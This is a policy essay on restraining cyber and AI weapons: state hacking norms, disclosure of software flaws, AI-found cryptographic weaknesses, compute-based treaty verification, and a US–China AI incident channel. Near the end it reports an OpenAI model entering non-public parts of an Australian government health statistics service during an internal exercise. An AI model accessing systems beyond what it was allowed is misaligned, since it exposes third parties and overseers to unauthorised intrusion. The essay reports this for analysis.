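The General Assembly endorsed the 2015 report on 23 December of that year. On the same day, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. They had entered the computers of three power distributors months earlier through infected email attachments and stolen passwords. That afternoon they took over the control screens and opened circuit breakers while operators watched. They then wiped computers and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so crews had to drive out and close the breakers by hand. The power was back within about six hours.

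In December 2016 a more automated program shut down a substation near Kyiv, cutting power to part of the city for about an hour. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both blackouts. Russia denied involvement. A power grid can be a lawful target in war, but Russia could hardly use that defense because it claimed at the time of the attacks to have no part in the war in eastern Ukraine.

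The same officers faced charges over NotPetya. In June 2017 the attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, but nobody could have unlocked the files. It spread using EternalBlue and passwords stolen from memory, so one unpatched machine could endanger a network of patched ones. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and it reached companies in Russia too. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

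In May 2023, Microsoft, the United States and its allies exposed Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that these governments link to the Chinese government. The group had entered American communications, energy, transport and water systems, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The hackers mostly used the administrators' own tools, so there was little malicious software to find. Because some of the targets had little value for spying, American agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis.

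China denies the accusation. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that, at a private meeting in Geneva, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. If so, China may have wanted the United States to know about the threat while keeping its remaining access hidden. The United States appears to do similar things. In 2019 The New York Times reported that the American government had placed hidden code in Russia's power grid.

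Meyer cites such hidden code as a sign that states often break the norms. The blackouts are clear breaches. Volt Typhoon is a harder case because the norm covers damage and disruption, and the group had caused neither. A norm that applies only once disruption begins gives little protection against a weapon that takes years to put in place and minutes to use.

Governments have kept accusing one another of cyberattacks. At the July 2026 plenary, Ukraine said that Russian cyberattacks on its energy and telephone networks were meant to amplify missile and drone strikes, and Iran accused the United States and Israel of hacking its infrastructure during their military attacks.

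### Naming and charging the attackers

Since 2014 the United States and its allies have increasingly named the governments they hold responsible for cyberattacks, often jointly and with technical details. Indictments also name individuals. Most of the accused stay at home and are never tried, but they can no longer travel safely to many countries.

The fall in Chinese intrusions after the 2014 charges is the best sign that indictments can help, but so much else happened around the same time that it is unclear how much the charges contributed. The United States blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018 and charged officers from the military unit responsible in 2020, but the same unit went on attacking Ukraine's grid. Cuba complained at the July plenary that many accusations were false and politically motivated, a claim that is easier to make when the accuser keeps its best evidence secret.

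Publication has a more dependable effect on the weapons themselves. When governments exposed Volt Typhoon, they told network owners what to look for. In December 2023 the FBI removed the group's software from hundreds of American home and office routers that the group had used to hide its traffic. The hackers began to build a replacement, but they had lost time and access, whether or not the exposure shamed the Chinese government.

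The norm that states should not let attackers use their territory had a brief success. In May 2021 a Russian-speaking ransomware gang forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the American east coast. President Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits to attack, and in January 2022 Russia arrested members of another ransomware gang. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation ended.

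### Contact lists and rules on software flaws

Confidence-building measures require less of governments. In May 2024 the UN opened a directory of diplomats and technical experts whom other countries can call about a cyber incident. UN staff send test messages to check that someone answers. Digital Watch reports very mixed feedback from states on how they use the directory, and they have not agreed on a standard form for messages.

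In 2013 Washington and Moscow agreed to use the existing link between their nuclear crisis centres for cyber warnings as well. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. American officials later found no sign that Russia had changed any votes, but stolen emails kept appearing until election day. Nobody outside Moscow knows whether Russia had planned to tamper with the vote, so the warning may or may not have prevented tampering.

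Countries have done better at providing practical help in at least one case. Tonga told the July plenary that its partners had responded swiftly, in line with the norms, when ransomware encrypted its national health system. Friendly countries might well have helped even without the norms.

Rules on disclosing software flaws come closest to limiting cyber weapons themselves. An intelligence agency that finds a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, can tell the maker, which protects everyone who uses the software, or keep it for spying and attack. In the United States, a committee of agencies makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. Britain published the rules of a similar process a year later.

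A state has less reason to keep a software flaw secret if someone else is likely to find it soon. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in a study from the same year, put the figure at 15% to 20%. If a state held 100 secret flaws, outsiders would find about 6 a year on the lower estimate and 15 to 20 on the higher one, and rivals might then be able to use those flaws too.

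The NSA said in 2015 that it disclosed more than 91% of the software flaws it reviewed, but it did not say whether it had used them first. It reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool. The government later reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including 10 that it had earlier decided to keep secret. Those ten are evidence that the reviews change decisions. But the government did not report how many flaws it still withholds, so outsiders cannot tell how large the American stockpile is or whether it is shrinking.

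Since September 2021, China has required companies to report new flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours of learning about them, often before a patch exists. Microsoft said in 2022 that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more zero-days. A duty to report flaws can therefore supply weapons as well as remove them, depending on who receives the reports.

### Whether norms have prevented the worst attacks

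No cyberattack is known to have killed large numbers of people, although for more than a decade several states have had the skill to cause serious harm. People who credit norms for this point out that governments have sometimes held back for reasons other than fear of retaliation. According to The New York Times, American planners considered hacking to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts before the 2003 invasion of Iraq but worried about damage to the world's banks. In 2011 American officials considered a cyberattack on Libya's air defences, but some feared that it would set a precedent for Russia and China, and the United States used conventional weapons instead.

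The Libyan case provides evidence that is usually missing for arms control, because some officials wanted to use a weapon and colleagues objected to the example it would set. But there was also too little time to prepare the attack. Although both cases suggest that an expectation of restraint can matter, they came before the UN norms of 2015, so they provide little evidence about whether the UN's list has strengthened that expectation.

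The limited usefulness of cyberattacks explains much of the restraint in their use. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hackers must trade off speed, severity and control. A severe attack takes long preparation, during which the defender may find the intruder, and a fast-spreading one may escape its makers' control, as NotPetya did. The two Ukrainian blackouts took many months to prepare and ended within hours. From October 2022 Russia destroyed far more of the grid with missiles and drones, so respect for a norm does not explain its restraint in hacking power stations.

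Deterrence explains the choice of victims better than a norm does. Russia attacked Ukraine's grid repeatedly but for years did nothing comparable to NATO members, which could retaliate, though the norm protects both equally. The contrast became less clear in December 2025, when hackers whom Polish officials linked to Russia tried to sabotage about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a NATO member, and a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million people. The power and heat stayed on, either because the defences worked or because the attackers held back.

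## 2023–2026: what is hidden and what is visible in advanced AI

A cyber tool is a file, so outsiders can hardly know how many a state has. The most capable AI models are files too, but training one takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A company can hide a finished model far more easily than the buildings where it was trained. Companies also keep much of their work secret, though only some of those secrets would become worthless if a rival learned them.

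### Which parts of AI depend on secrecy

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. A model still works when others know about it, and hundreds of millions of people use models without seeing their weights. The main danger is theft. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. A thief with enough chips could run the same model and study it for ways around its safeguards. The owner would lose its lead but still have a working model.

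A training method also keeps working after a rival learns it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, but hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and explained its training method. DeepSeek may already have been pursuing the approach, but o1 had shown that it worked.

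Announcing an unreleased model makes it less likely to surprise a rival but does not reduce its capability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that, before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI said the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI planned to limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. Rivals learned from the announcement that Astra existed and roughly how capable it was, so they could strengthen their defences, but Astra was still just as good at finding flaws.

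The attacks that a model discovers fit the definition of a concealment-dependent weapon much better than the model itself does. The model is more like a weapons laboratory than a weapon, because after a patch ends an attack on one software flaw, the model can look for another.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. They withheld their methods, the exact dates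 of the discoveries and the names of the affected algorithms.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when the attacks it found affected no system in use and so had no immediate value to an attacker. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

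The public had first heard of the secret findings from three US agencies on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its guidance, the NSA listed several encryption methods to remove but did not say anyone had broken them.

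The list gave outsiders a clue. That same day, Valsorda (2026) inferred from it in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. A day later, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authorities (the organizations that vouch for websites) that used keys based on P-256, one of these curves. Martin (2026) notes in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that Google did not explain why it had singled out P-256.

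The inference may be wrong. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the head of Cloudflare, an internet company the government had briefed, advised people to assume that RSA, another common method, was also at risk. But it would be hard to tell millions of website operators which method to replace without also telling rival codebreakers where to look. Outsiders can often guess what a secret attack targets once defenders begin to respond, even if the attack's owner has admitted only that it exists.

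### How a cipher can be broken and still safe for now

Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. A computer chooses a secret number k, takes a public point P on a curve, and adds P to itself until it has k copies:

Q = kP

It can safely publish Q, because the best published general method for working out k on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attacker performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. A new method that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would cut this to about 40,000 years, and one that needed 2⁸⁰ steps, to two weeks. Cryptographers might call the curve broken in both cases, although only the second attack would be practical.

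These speeds and step counts are invented to illustrate how a discovery could be serious without being an immediate threat. Ollie Whitehouse, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use it. This suggests that the attack needs resources few organizations besides governments have.

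Unlike most attacks on software flaws, an attack on encryption can also remain useful after it is disclosed. The NSA warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Changing the cipher protects new messages but not the copies adversaries have already stored.

### How defenders and the government responded

The warning moved several deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would begin showing full-page warnings on affected websites on 15 March 2027. AsiaOne reported in *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was dropping the same standard. Britain kept its existing deadline of 2030 for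 the most important systems. Neither browser maker had a public description of the attack, so they probably trusted the warning or had received a private briefing.

The US government also tried to slow further discoveries. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries a Reuters report, citing two unnamed sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see important findings first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who learned what and when.

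The case for a delay is that defenders need months or years to replace a cipher, while an attacker could use a published method at once. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, objects that secrecy leaves most experts unable to judge the danger and may lead to a rushed and expensive migration. He also told Reuters that nobody can keep a monopoly on mathematics. The joint statement partly supports him because two American companies made their discoveries separately, but they did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind.

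Nobody has reported that Washington discussed a joint pause with Beijing. Such a pause would be very hard to verify, because a small team could look for these weaknesses with a model it already had.

### What a training run needs

Training the largest models is much harder to hide. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold is still a convenient example. The number of chips a developer needs is

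chips = total operations / (useful operations per chip per second × seconds of training)

A chip common in 2023 can deliver about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so finishing the run in that time takes about 29,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including a share of the cooling and other equipment, they draw about 40 megawatts.

Most developers no longer publish such figures, so a current example requires a guess. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If the largest training runs kept growing four- or fivefold a year, one at the end of 2026 would take about 4 × 10²⁷. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which many new data centres use, can each perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second using roughly 2 kilowatts.

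| 100-day training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations, 2023 chips | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| The same, with methods ten times as efficient | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 4 × 10²⁷ operations, Blackwell chips | 460,000 | 930 megawatts |
| The same, with methods ten times as efficient | 46,000 | 93 megawatts |

The largest run would use about as much power as a big nuclear reactor produces. A 4-megawatt cluster could fit inside an ordinary data centre without attracting attention.

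### How well outsiders can find the sites and chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large site needs cooling equipment as well as power lines and substations. In 2025 Epoch AI used satellite images and building permits to map some of the largest American sites, and estimated their power partly from the cooling units. Epoch AI estimated that the first version of the map covered only about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. In April 2025 an American environmental law group photographed xAI's site in Memphis with a thermal camera and found at least 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15.

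Both examples come from the United States, where permits are public and anyone can hire an aircraft. A government watching China would depend more on satellites and spies. Photographs cannot show what chips are calculating, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as only a supplement to stronger methods. The paper also separates checking known data centres from the harder task of ruling out hidden sites or large scattered collections of chips.

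Chips can also be counted in the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. But even the manufacturer may not know where its chips will go. CSIS reported in 2025 that another firm had ordered more than two million chip components from TSMC that ended up with Huawei, a Chinese company under American sanctions.

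Smuggling is the best test of how well anyone can track chips after they leave the factory. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median would be enough for almost five simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations, though the chips were probably spread among many buyers. The wide range suggests that American controls did not produce a reliable count.

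Smugglers have also prepared for inspections. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and said workers had replaced the chips' labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China, alleging that the group had shown inspectors dummy servers. Inspectors who count servers therefore also need to check that the servers contain working chips.

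### Why computing power is an imperfect measure

Compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, is an indirect measure of what a model can do. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a level of ability that took 10²⁶ operations to reach in October 2023 would take about one twenty-seventh as many by December 2026, which roughly 1,100 of the 2023 chips could perform in 100 days.

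DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which competed with leading American models on many tests, on a small cluster of 2,048 chips in less than two months. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, so it understates what the company needed. More efficient methods also help developers with the largest clusters, so anyone who wants to build the most capable model still has a reason to use as many chips as possible. Efficiency therefore makes it much harder to stop a rival from reaching a known level of ability than to notice an attempt to take the lead.

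A developer could also divide a training run among several sites. Chips normally exchange results constantly, which favours putting them close together. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately for long periods and then combine their results. In their experiment, it cut communication 500-fold. With ten sites of 2,900 chips each, a run of 10²⁶ operations would draw only about 4 megawatts at each site. Such methods have been harder to use for the largest models, but companies already link big data centres for training.

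Some abilities also come from computation after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it has more time to reason or many copies work together. Daley notes that such techniques can add capabilities without a new training run, so a limit on training alone would not cover them. A monitor could still see the data centres that run the model, but those centres might be serving ordinary customers.

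### Between missile silos and biotechnology

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into their "dead zone" of technologies that are widely used and hard to distinguish, whereas Daley places frontier compute between missile silos and biotechnology. A large training cluster is a physical installation with a concentrated supply chain, but the same cluster may serve companies, researchers, spies and the armed forces.

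The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Vaynman and Volpe classify AI as a whole, while Daley classifies the equipment that trains the largest models. An outside observer can tell a gigawatt data centre from a warehouse but cannot tell whether the data centre is training a weapons model or answering customers' questions. Limits on the amount of compute would therefore be easier to check than limits on its purpose. Inspectors checking the purpose could learn how quickly a country can mobilize its chips and which sites do military work.

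Daley's more favourable placement of compute may not last. Compute could move into the dead zone, as space technology did around 1970, if developers learned to train dangerous models on a few thousand chips. Almost any commercial data centre could house that many.

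## 2023–2026: which restraint mechanisms could transfer to AI

Large data centres resemble the submarine launch tubes that SALT I limited. They are slow to build and hard to hide, and a country that reveals how many chips it owns can still use them. But chips, unlike launch tubes, have many uses, so inspectors who had counted the chips would still need another way to check what they were being used for.

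### Counting and locating chips

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published the most ambitious proposal based on counting chips. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common chip in 2023, would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site. Members would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify.

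At these thresholds, the visibility of large data centres is little help to inspectors. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 290 of the 2023 chips for 100 days and draws about 400 kilowatts, and sixteen chips fit in two servers. The treaty sets its limits low because training methods keep improving, so a higher limit would soon allow dangerous models. But low limits mean inspectors must search ordinary server rooms, a problem closer to the one governments faced with biological laboratories. The institute acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist and that better training methods could weaken it.

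Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. They suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical, since leading developers already work near that scale. The higher threshold would be much easier to check but would leave more activity unregulated.

Chips could also help to prove where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light,

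maximum distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Timing its replies to several servers may be enough to show which country it is in, without revealing the building or what the chip is doing.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to verify the location of its chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over fears that chips it sold there could be secretly tracked or disabled. Under New START, Russia could examine the American radiation detectors before inspectors used them. China would find it far harder to confirm that an American AI chip had no hidden functions, because such a chip has tens of billions of transistors.

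### Export controls

Controls on machine tools made it harder for the Soviet Union to build quiet propellers, but officials learned about Toshiba Machine's sale of these tools too late to stop it. Such controls work best when there are few suppliers, the buyer cannot make a substitute, and officials discover illegal sales in time. AI chips have few suppliers, but, as smuggling has shown, officials may learn about a sale late.

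China is also trying to make its own substitutes. On 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese organizations rent in overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own supply, which he thought was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its leverage and much of its ability to count Chinese chips through the supply chain.

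Export controls slow the country they target but require no restraint from the country that imposes them. Baker and colleagues suggest that countries could relax blanket bans if they could verify how buyers used exported chips. The United States has not offered that bargain. It kept chip controls out of its September talks with China on AI, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

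### Checking what the chips do

Baker and colleagues list four things that a state would have to prove: that its declared models and their outputs come from the process it described, that the models pass any tests the agreement requires, that it has accounted for all the computing at its known data centres, and that it has no hidden ones. A violator would exploit the weakest check. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a false statement about a known site but a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, a violator would use a hidden site and face only a 20% chance of being caught.

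Baker and colleagues propose six ways of gathering evidence, which they call layers. In principle, each could work without the others.

| Layer | What it would examine | What the other side might learn | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Protected records of the programs a chip has run | Potentially everything the chip does, unless the system filters it | Some versions are common in ordinary cybersecurity, but using them against a hostile state poses unsolved problems |
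| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Code, data and parts of a model, unless analysed confidentially | Engineers must still design suitable devices or adapt existing ones |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals | How busy a site is, and when | Both the sensors and the analysis need research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Whatever the staff know | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
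| Interviews | Answers from selected staff | Internal plans and working methods | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Spying, intercepted messages and hacking | Whatever the agency finds | Already in use |

One way to check a declared training run is to repeat parts of it. The developer saves the model at regular intervals, and inspectors choose some of the intervals at random and run them again. If a share f of the intervals is false and the inspectors repeat n of them, their chance of finding at least one false interval is approximately

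P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of 1,000 intervals are false, repeating 59 of them gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval and takes roughly 6% of the original computing. The inspectors need the developer's code, data and partly trained model, so they would run the test on a small cluster that both countries had physically secured. This arrangement resembles the information barriers designed for nuclear warheads and raises the same worry about hidden functions. Chips can also produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the test must distinguish normal variation from a false record.

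Power sensors could then test whether the declared work accounts for all of a site's activity. They would disclose much less than a network tap but be less precise. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% uncertainty equals 5,000 chips. In 100 days, 5,000 Blackwells could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the largest current runs but 40 times the draft treaty's limit.

The neutron test in the INF Treaty worked because it only had to show whether a canister held one warhead or three. Checking the total amount of computing would be similarly simple, but inspectors would need to see much more of the work to determine whether a model is meant for weapons research. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to all the obstacles they identified, but they relied on published research, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews. They warn that the on-chip and off-chip layers will probably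 remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. Daley cites an experiment that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks but did not test a whole system against a hostile state.

### Insiders and intelligence

The West learned the scale of the Soviet germ programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who managed to leave and found people who believed him. An AI project could have thousands of employees, many with friends at other companies. If each of 3,000 people independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 95%.

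The Soviet record suggests a much lower rate. Biopreparat had about 9,000 leading scientists and engineers, and the time it ran before Pasechnik defected implies about a 7% chance of exposure per year. If all 9,000 had known enough to expose it, each would have had less than a one-in-100,000 chance of doing so per year. At that rate, a project with 3,000 people would have about a 2% annual chance of exposure. Many of the 9,000 knew too little to be useful witnesses, so the rate was higher among those who knew enough. Still, the secrecy of the surrounding state affects a project's chance of exposure far more than the size of its staff.

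California has protected some whistleblowers at leading AI companies since January 2026, but its law cannot protect someone in Beijing who talks to a foreign government. An international programme would need a safe way to report and somewhere for the whistleblower to go afterward. Baker and colleagues consider staff reports one of the easiest layers to start, but say their effectiveness would depend on how many people were involved in a violation and how loyal they were.

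Insiders could help most in combination with other methods. If whistleblowers, interviews and foreign intelligence each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 66%. That is above the 57% needed in Coe and Vaynman's model for a hidden weapon with a gain of 4 in the worked example, but below the 91% needed for a gain of 6. The failures would probably be correlated, however, because a state that keeps a secret from most of its own staff makes all three methods less effective.

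The report would also have to come in time. The four-month delay in spotting a new *Typhoon* submarine did little harm, but in four months a developer could finish a training run and copy the model. Daley argues that discovering a banned run after that point is informative but too late to serve as a warning.

### How better monitoring can narrow the room for agreement

Daley examines this problem using a hypothetical, fairly modest agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare any training run above a certain size in advance. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed, and a joint technical body would compare these records with chip inventories and request managed access if it found a discrepancy. The agreement would warn each side of the other's progress but would not limit the abilities of either side's models.

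Taken as a series, even these records might show how often a laboratory ran experiments, and breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing supply was. An intelligence agency could combine the records with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. It could also store the records and study them again years later with better AI.

Daley argues that better monitoring can start a cycle that leaves two governments further from agreement. The watched state expects better analysis to uncover more secrets, so it provides less data. The other state then doubts its compliance more and asks for more access, which makes the watched state even more cautious. Opponents in either country can use the remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard.

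The bargaining model from the first section supports part of this argument. In its worked example, if what the watching state learns from inspection raises its value from conflict above 7.3, it prefers to exploit that knowledge rather than keep the agreement. If a new analytical tool raised this value from 7.2 to 7.4, the agreement would collapse even if the tool also made cheating much easier to detect.

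Better satellites made SALT I easier to reach, which makes it the best counterexample to Daley's argument. The argument is strongest for monitoring that needs the watched state's cooperation, because the state can respond by refusing access. A state has fewer ways to hide its buildings and power lines from satellites.

Another reply is that many leaks would do little damage, because they would not make conflict more attractive to the other side. Leaking the location of a laboratory's military computing might do so, but leaking its meeting schedule probably would not. This distinction helps, but it is harder to draw in AI than in missile inspections, because a commercial training method could also help a rival government overtake its competitor.

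Daley accepts that some information will always leak and proposes ways to slow the loop. Monitoring systems should separate findings about compliance from all other information, and the monitored state should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. Experts trusted by both sides should test how much cheating a system could detect and publish the uncertainty in their results, so that opponents could not simply invent a new technical objection each time agreement was close. An international Group of Scientific Experts did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with separate national or unofficial exercises.

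### Why a leader might refuse

Warning is useful to a country that fears being surprised. Daley points out that a country expecting its lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival. The rival could use the time to catch up or prepare a response.

A simple comparison shows why the size of the lead matters. Let p be the leader's estimate of its chance of making a decisive advance first. Let G be what it would gain by surprising its rival and L what it would lose if its rival surprised it. If mutual warning removed both possibilities, the leader would refuse it when

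pG > (1 − p)L

At p = 0.8, a country has reason to accept warning only if the harm from being surprised is more than four times the gain from surprising its rival. At p = 0.55, the harm needs to be only about 1.2 times the gain. A country with a narrow or uncertain lead therefore has much more reason to accept warning.

American statements support Daley only in part. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yet the United States proposed the AI alert channel while it believed it was ahead. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent doubted that there would be talks if China were leading, and said the United States intended to spread its own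 practices worldwide. A leading country may want an agreement that lets it set the rules. However, the channel required little of the United States, so proposing it does not show that the country would accept monitoring of its training runs.

A state leading in AI might also value warning because some openness could prevent an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would sabotage a state's attempt to gain AI dominance before it succeeded. If that is right, the leader cannot count on keeping its advantage. The argument assumes that a rival would find the project in time and dare to attack a nuclear power, and both are uncertain.

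### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. China's commerce ministry described the first AI dialogue as part of that week's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced another round for November. The White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the president's preferred name for AI.

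Neither government explained what counted as an incident. It was also unclear what notifications each side would give (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

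The same article describes an incident that shows why a definition matters. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records. If an American model entered a Chinese government system this way, Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack. A prompt explanation could help, but the sender would have to admit the failure and might reveal a model its rival did not know about.

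Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures because they impose no limits and include no verification. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was also modest, but it restricted what captains could do, and the two navies met every year to discuss incidents that both had usually seen. The AI channel has no such rules or annual meetings, and only one side may know about an AI incident, at least at first.

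The cyber link that Washington and Moscow set up in 2013 is a closer comparison, because its users also had to explain events that the other side could not easily observe. However, the warning that the United States sent over it in 2016 had no provable effect. Test messages like those the UN sends to the contacts in its cyber directory would be an inexpensive first test of the AI channel.

China's past conduct makes such a test worthwhile. China cancelled talks with the United States on military safety at sea in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two governments may do better now, since they also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a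 new AI safety*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency.

### What the November meeting produced

Bessent expected the November exchange to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep people in charge of them. The governments announced no separate date for the dialogue before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

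The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is vaguer. It reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, but it mentions neither a pledge on military decisions nor the incident channel. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

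The statement extends a narrower one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the naval pledges of 1991, it lets each government restrain itself without admitting inspectors. Those pledges led to withdrawals of weapons, but the AI statement covers procedures inside military headquarters, where outsiders cannot see whether an officer considered an AI system's advice or merely approved it.

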